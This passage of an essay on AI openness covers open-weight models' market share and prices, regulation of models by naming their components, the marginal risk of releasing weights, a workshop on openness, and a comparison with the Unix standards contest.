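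The third step fits the years before 2023 best. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google, Meta and OpenAI then accounted for 40–60% of all downloads from Hugging Face. Their share later fell sharply. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese organisations received 17.1% of downloads and those from American ones 15.8%. Unaffiliated individuals accounted for 33.8%, and international or online groups for 23.8%. The most popular single source, with 16.4%, was a community that repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers, ahead of DeepSeek with 9.6%.

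These figures don't show that power has spread as widely as downloads have. A group that repackages DeepSeek's model still depends on DeepSeek to produce it, and Longpre and colleagues warn that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models may be the start of a new consolidation. Interconnects AI, a newsletter, counts only four substantial providers in the market for closed models and many more in the open one, but calls the adoption of open models "brutally concentrated". Download counts also don't measure who owns the processors or makes the money.

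Prices are a harder test, because real competition should lower them. Mozilla reports that the lowest price for a model in GPT-4's class fell to about a sixtieth of its original level over 45 months. Better chips and more efficient models would have lowered prices anyway, so the fall alone is weak evidence of competition. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites more direct evidence from one online marketplace, where open models' share changed with their price and ability relative to closed ones, so customers were evidently treating the two as substitutes.

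By the summer of 2026 open-weight models had a large share of some markets. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that in August they handled 56% of the tokens passing through Vercel's gateway, a service that sends developers' requests to many different models. The average price per token fell by 23.2%. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a similar service, had open weights. Both figures need some caution, since many customers buy directly from the big AI companies. Longpre and colleagues examined OpenRouter as a possible data source but rejected it, partly because its traffic leans towards models that aren't available through an API elsewhere.

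Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) uses the company's own index to find the strongest model a customer can get at each budget. An open-weight model was the best buy at 41% of budgets in June. By the end of October, that had fallen to 3%, all at the low end. DeepSeek's price increase in August may have contributed.

This could be a sign of open weights' influence, although it looks like a defeat for them. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". If a closed laboratory charges too much, its customers can switch to a downloadable model, so it has to offer better value even to customers who never switch. Village's figures fit this explanation, but they would look the same if closed laboratories had simply become more efficient.

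Widder and colleagues were probably too pessimistic about the market for using models. In 2023 they wrote that even the most open systems do not "on their own" ensure meaningful competition, but far less open models now compete with closed ones for a large volume of work. A defender of their view could reply that this competition came from Chinese companies' money, and that openness only helped. That reply is hard to refute because Widder and colleagues only made a claim about what open systems ensure by themselves.

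Their claim about resources has held up better. Cheap tokens give customers no say over who owns the data centres, and Kimi K3 needs at least twenty processors of a kind that few organisations can afford. Access to training data has worsened, judging by downloads on Hugging Face. The competition also depends on a few developers that may stop releasing weights whenever it suits them.

### Naming the component instead

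Widder and colleagues ask what openness can achieve as a whole. Other scholars think that is the wrong unit. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, want to replace the scale from closed to open with a matrix that rates each component separately. They list data, model artifacts (such as weights), source code, documentation, metadata and infrastructure. They keep the word "openness", but their reasoning supports a bolder proposal, which is to name the component in every law and policy and drop the word:

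1. A developer can release or withhold each component separately.
2. Each component brings its own benefits and risks.
3. A rule about "open AI" will therefore cover some components that don't serve its purpose and miss some that do.
4. Lawmakers should name the component they mean.

The table gives examples for the second step.

| Component | A benefit of release | A concern |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone with the hardware can run and adapt the model | Nobody can recall it or keep its safeguards in place |
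| Training data | Outsiders can trace errors and look for copied text | Privacy and copyright |
| Training code | Other laboratories can repeat the method | Careless rivals can catch up too |
| Documentation | Buyers and regulators can compare models | It may reveal trade secrets |

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports a poll in which AI experts were split on whether to ban future "open-source AI models" that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. If a legislature passed such a ban using the Open Source Initiative's definition, a company could avoid it by releasing dangerous weights but keeping the training code secret, because the model would not count as open source. Auditors would lose access to code that helps them, while attackers could still use the weights.

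One objection to the first step is that components are less separate than they look. Paris and colleagues warn that people might recover training data by using a model, even if its developer has released only the weights. Lawmakers can deal with this by naming combinations of components, though this makes the rules longer.

The second step has a bigger gap, since what a model can do matters more than which component is released. *Beyond the Binary* found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text generators on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times the size of others. A rule for "models with public weights" would treat a weak model and a leading one alike. *Beyond the Binary* instead proposes tiers, in which developers release a model only after an assessment shows that they can manage its risks. A good rule would therefore specify both a component and a level of ability.

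Defenders of the word can also object that people need a short term for the general idea, and that a law can define one. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses "open source" but also lists the parts a developer must publish to qualify for the exemption. Such a list makes the requirements clear whatever the label. For public debate, "open-weight" is as short as "open source" and more informative.

### Marginal risk

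Disputes over whether to release weights often depend on "marginal risk", the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by closed models and other technology. Smith and colleagues recommend weighing it alongside the total risk. If an open-weight model gives instructions already widely available in libraries, its marginal risk is close to zero even though the instructions are dangerous.

The better closed models are protected, the greater the marginal risk of releasing an equally able open one. Suppose 100 people ask a hosted model to help them commit fraud, and the owner's filters stop 90 of them. If 40% of those 90 could run a downloaded model of the same ability and remove its safeguards, releasing one would let 36 more people get help. If the filters had stopped only 20 people, the release would let 8 more get help.

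The strongest evidence that marginal risk is low is the weakness of that protection. Smith and colleagues cite recent work that attributes many harms to how capable and widely available a model is, and finds that people also misuse popular closed models on a large scale. Open-weight models also trail closed ones, by four months on average in 2026, according to Epoch AI. By the time the public can download a model with a new ability, paying customers have usually had that ability for a while, and defenders have had some warning.

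On the other side, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report of an open-weight model turning published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. *Beyond the Binary* says that anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, at little cost. It found no widespread catastrophic misuse as of July 2025, but warned against taking this as proof of safety while models were improving quickly.

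Neither body of evidence measures marginal risk directly. The report on security fixes shows what an open-weight model can do, but measuring the added risk also requires knowing how many attackers a closed model's owner would have stopped. Misuse of closed models shows that their protection is imperfect, but it may still stop some attackers. In the fraud example, the added risk depended on whether the filters stopped 90 people or 20, and nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how many real attackers are stopped.

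The choice of baseline can also hide a growing danger. If each new open-weight model raises the number of successful attacks by 5% compared with the models before it, every release looks harmless, but after ten releases the number has grown by 63%. To avoid this, a regulator would also have to compare each release with the models available on a fixed earlier date.

American policy has so far favoured release. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

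### Why precise words would not end the dispute

Smith and colleagues ran a workshop that suggests people disagree about more than vocabulary when they discuss openness in AI, so naming components would not settle the matter. Seventy-five people registered, of whom 41 worked mainly in universities, 15 for civil society or non-profit groups, 11 in industry, 7 in government and one at a foundation. After a day of talks, participants worked for a second day in mixed groups of seven to nine. Each group imagined the world it wanted in ten years and AI's part in it, then proposed actions to get there, and then listed questions for research. The organisers didn't ask for consensus, because doing so can silence minority views.

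The groups largely agreed about the future. They wanted shared prosperity, democratic control of AI and protection of the environment, and they saw openness as a condition for all of it. They diverged when they had to propose actions, and Smith and colleagues identify four tensions:

- whether openness is an end in itself or a means to something else, such as equality;
- whether to release more models or to help more people use the existing ones;
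- whether openness should be compulsory or depend on the circumstances;
- whether openness is enough, or is worth something only if people govern and use it well.

Clearer terms would ease some of these disagreements. One group wrote both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". These demands are compatible if the first is about a company's model and the second is about recordings that belong to a small community. But clearer terms would not reconcile the proposal for a "safe harbor for open developers" with the proposal to make developers liable for foreseeable harm. People who value openness for its own sake have reason to protect anyone who practises it, while those who see it as a means will want to know what it led to.

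Smith and colleagues also conclude that a spectrum of openness makes companies hard to criticise, since a company can find a respectable value to justify almost any position on it. This is plausible, but the workshop did not study how companies behave. David Gray Widder was one of the paper's many contributors, so the paper isn't independent support for his earlier argument about corporate power. The participants were mostly based in the United States, and a researcher who had helped to run the workshop led the analysis. She and her colleagues inferred the tensions more from conflicting proposals than from disagreements that participants voiced. The study is good evidence of the kinds of disagreement that exist among people who favour openness, but not of how common each kind is.

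### Is the Unix contest a good analogy?

The dispute resembles the contest over open systems in the 1980s. Computer makers at that time agreed that "open" was good and defined it to suit their own products, as AI companies do now. Both groups also competed over what to keep proprietary. IBM and Digital shared interfaces but withheld their code, while OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but withheld the data and training code. In both periods, customers most wanted to be able to switch suppliers.

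The analogy with open systems is closest for APIs, because OpenAI still decides what its own service accepts, much as AT&T did with System V. X/Open wrote tests and let any system that passed carry the X/Open brand, regardless of whose code it contained. The same approach may work for AI services, since a neutral body could test whether a service handles requests correctly without seeing the model behind it.

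This kind of test would be much harder to run for open source AI. The tester would have to judge whether a description of secret data is good enough for someone to build an equivalent model. The Open Source Initiative has declined to review individual systems, and it has no trademark in the term "open source" to withhold, whereas X/Open could refuse its brand to a system that failed.

The two disputes differ more deeply over secrecy. Chuang and colleagues describe the openness of Open Systems Interconnection as the ability to work with "black box" systems from different makers, and the Unix standards worked in much the same way. A buyer didn't need to see inside a machine that responded correctly to standard calls. Many people who want open AI object to the black box itself. They want to know what a model learned from and why it behaves as it does, which they can't find out through a standard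 interface.

The Unix makers also needed one another in a way that AI developers don't. If a stock program ran on AIX but not on Ultrix, the whole project had failed, so every quarrel between the makers damaged the product they had promised. A customer can use Kimi for one task and DeepSeek for another without any agreement between their developers. Open-weight models won most of the traffic on Vercel's gateway while people were still arguing about what to call them. If the analogy with Unix held, divisions among the "open" suppliers should have handed the market to a closed rival, as divisions among the Unix makers arguably handed it to Microsoft.

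Releasing model weights also raises safety concerns that Unix standards did not. Buyers who chose a bad Unix standard lost money, but they could correct the mistake with their next purchase. Nobody had to worry that publishing a list of system calls would help criminals or could never be undone. Someone who reasons from Unix alone will therefore tend to underrate the case for caution about releasing weights.

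People in the AI dispute recognise that a free licence doesn't give anyone the hardware to train a large model. Widder and colleagues put computing power at the centre of their argument in 2023, and participants in Smith and colleagues' workshop called for public computing facilities, but there is still no agreement on who should pay for the hardware. In the Unix contest, by contrast, Kelty thinks people overlooked the problem of intellectual property.
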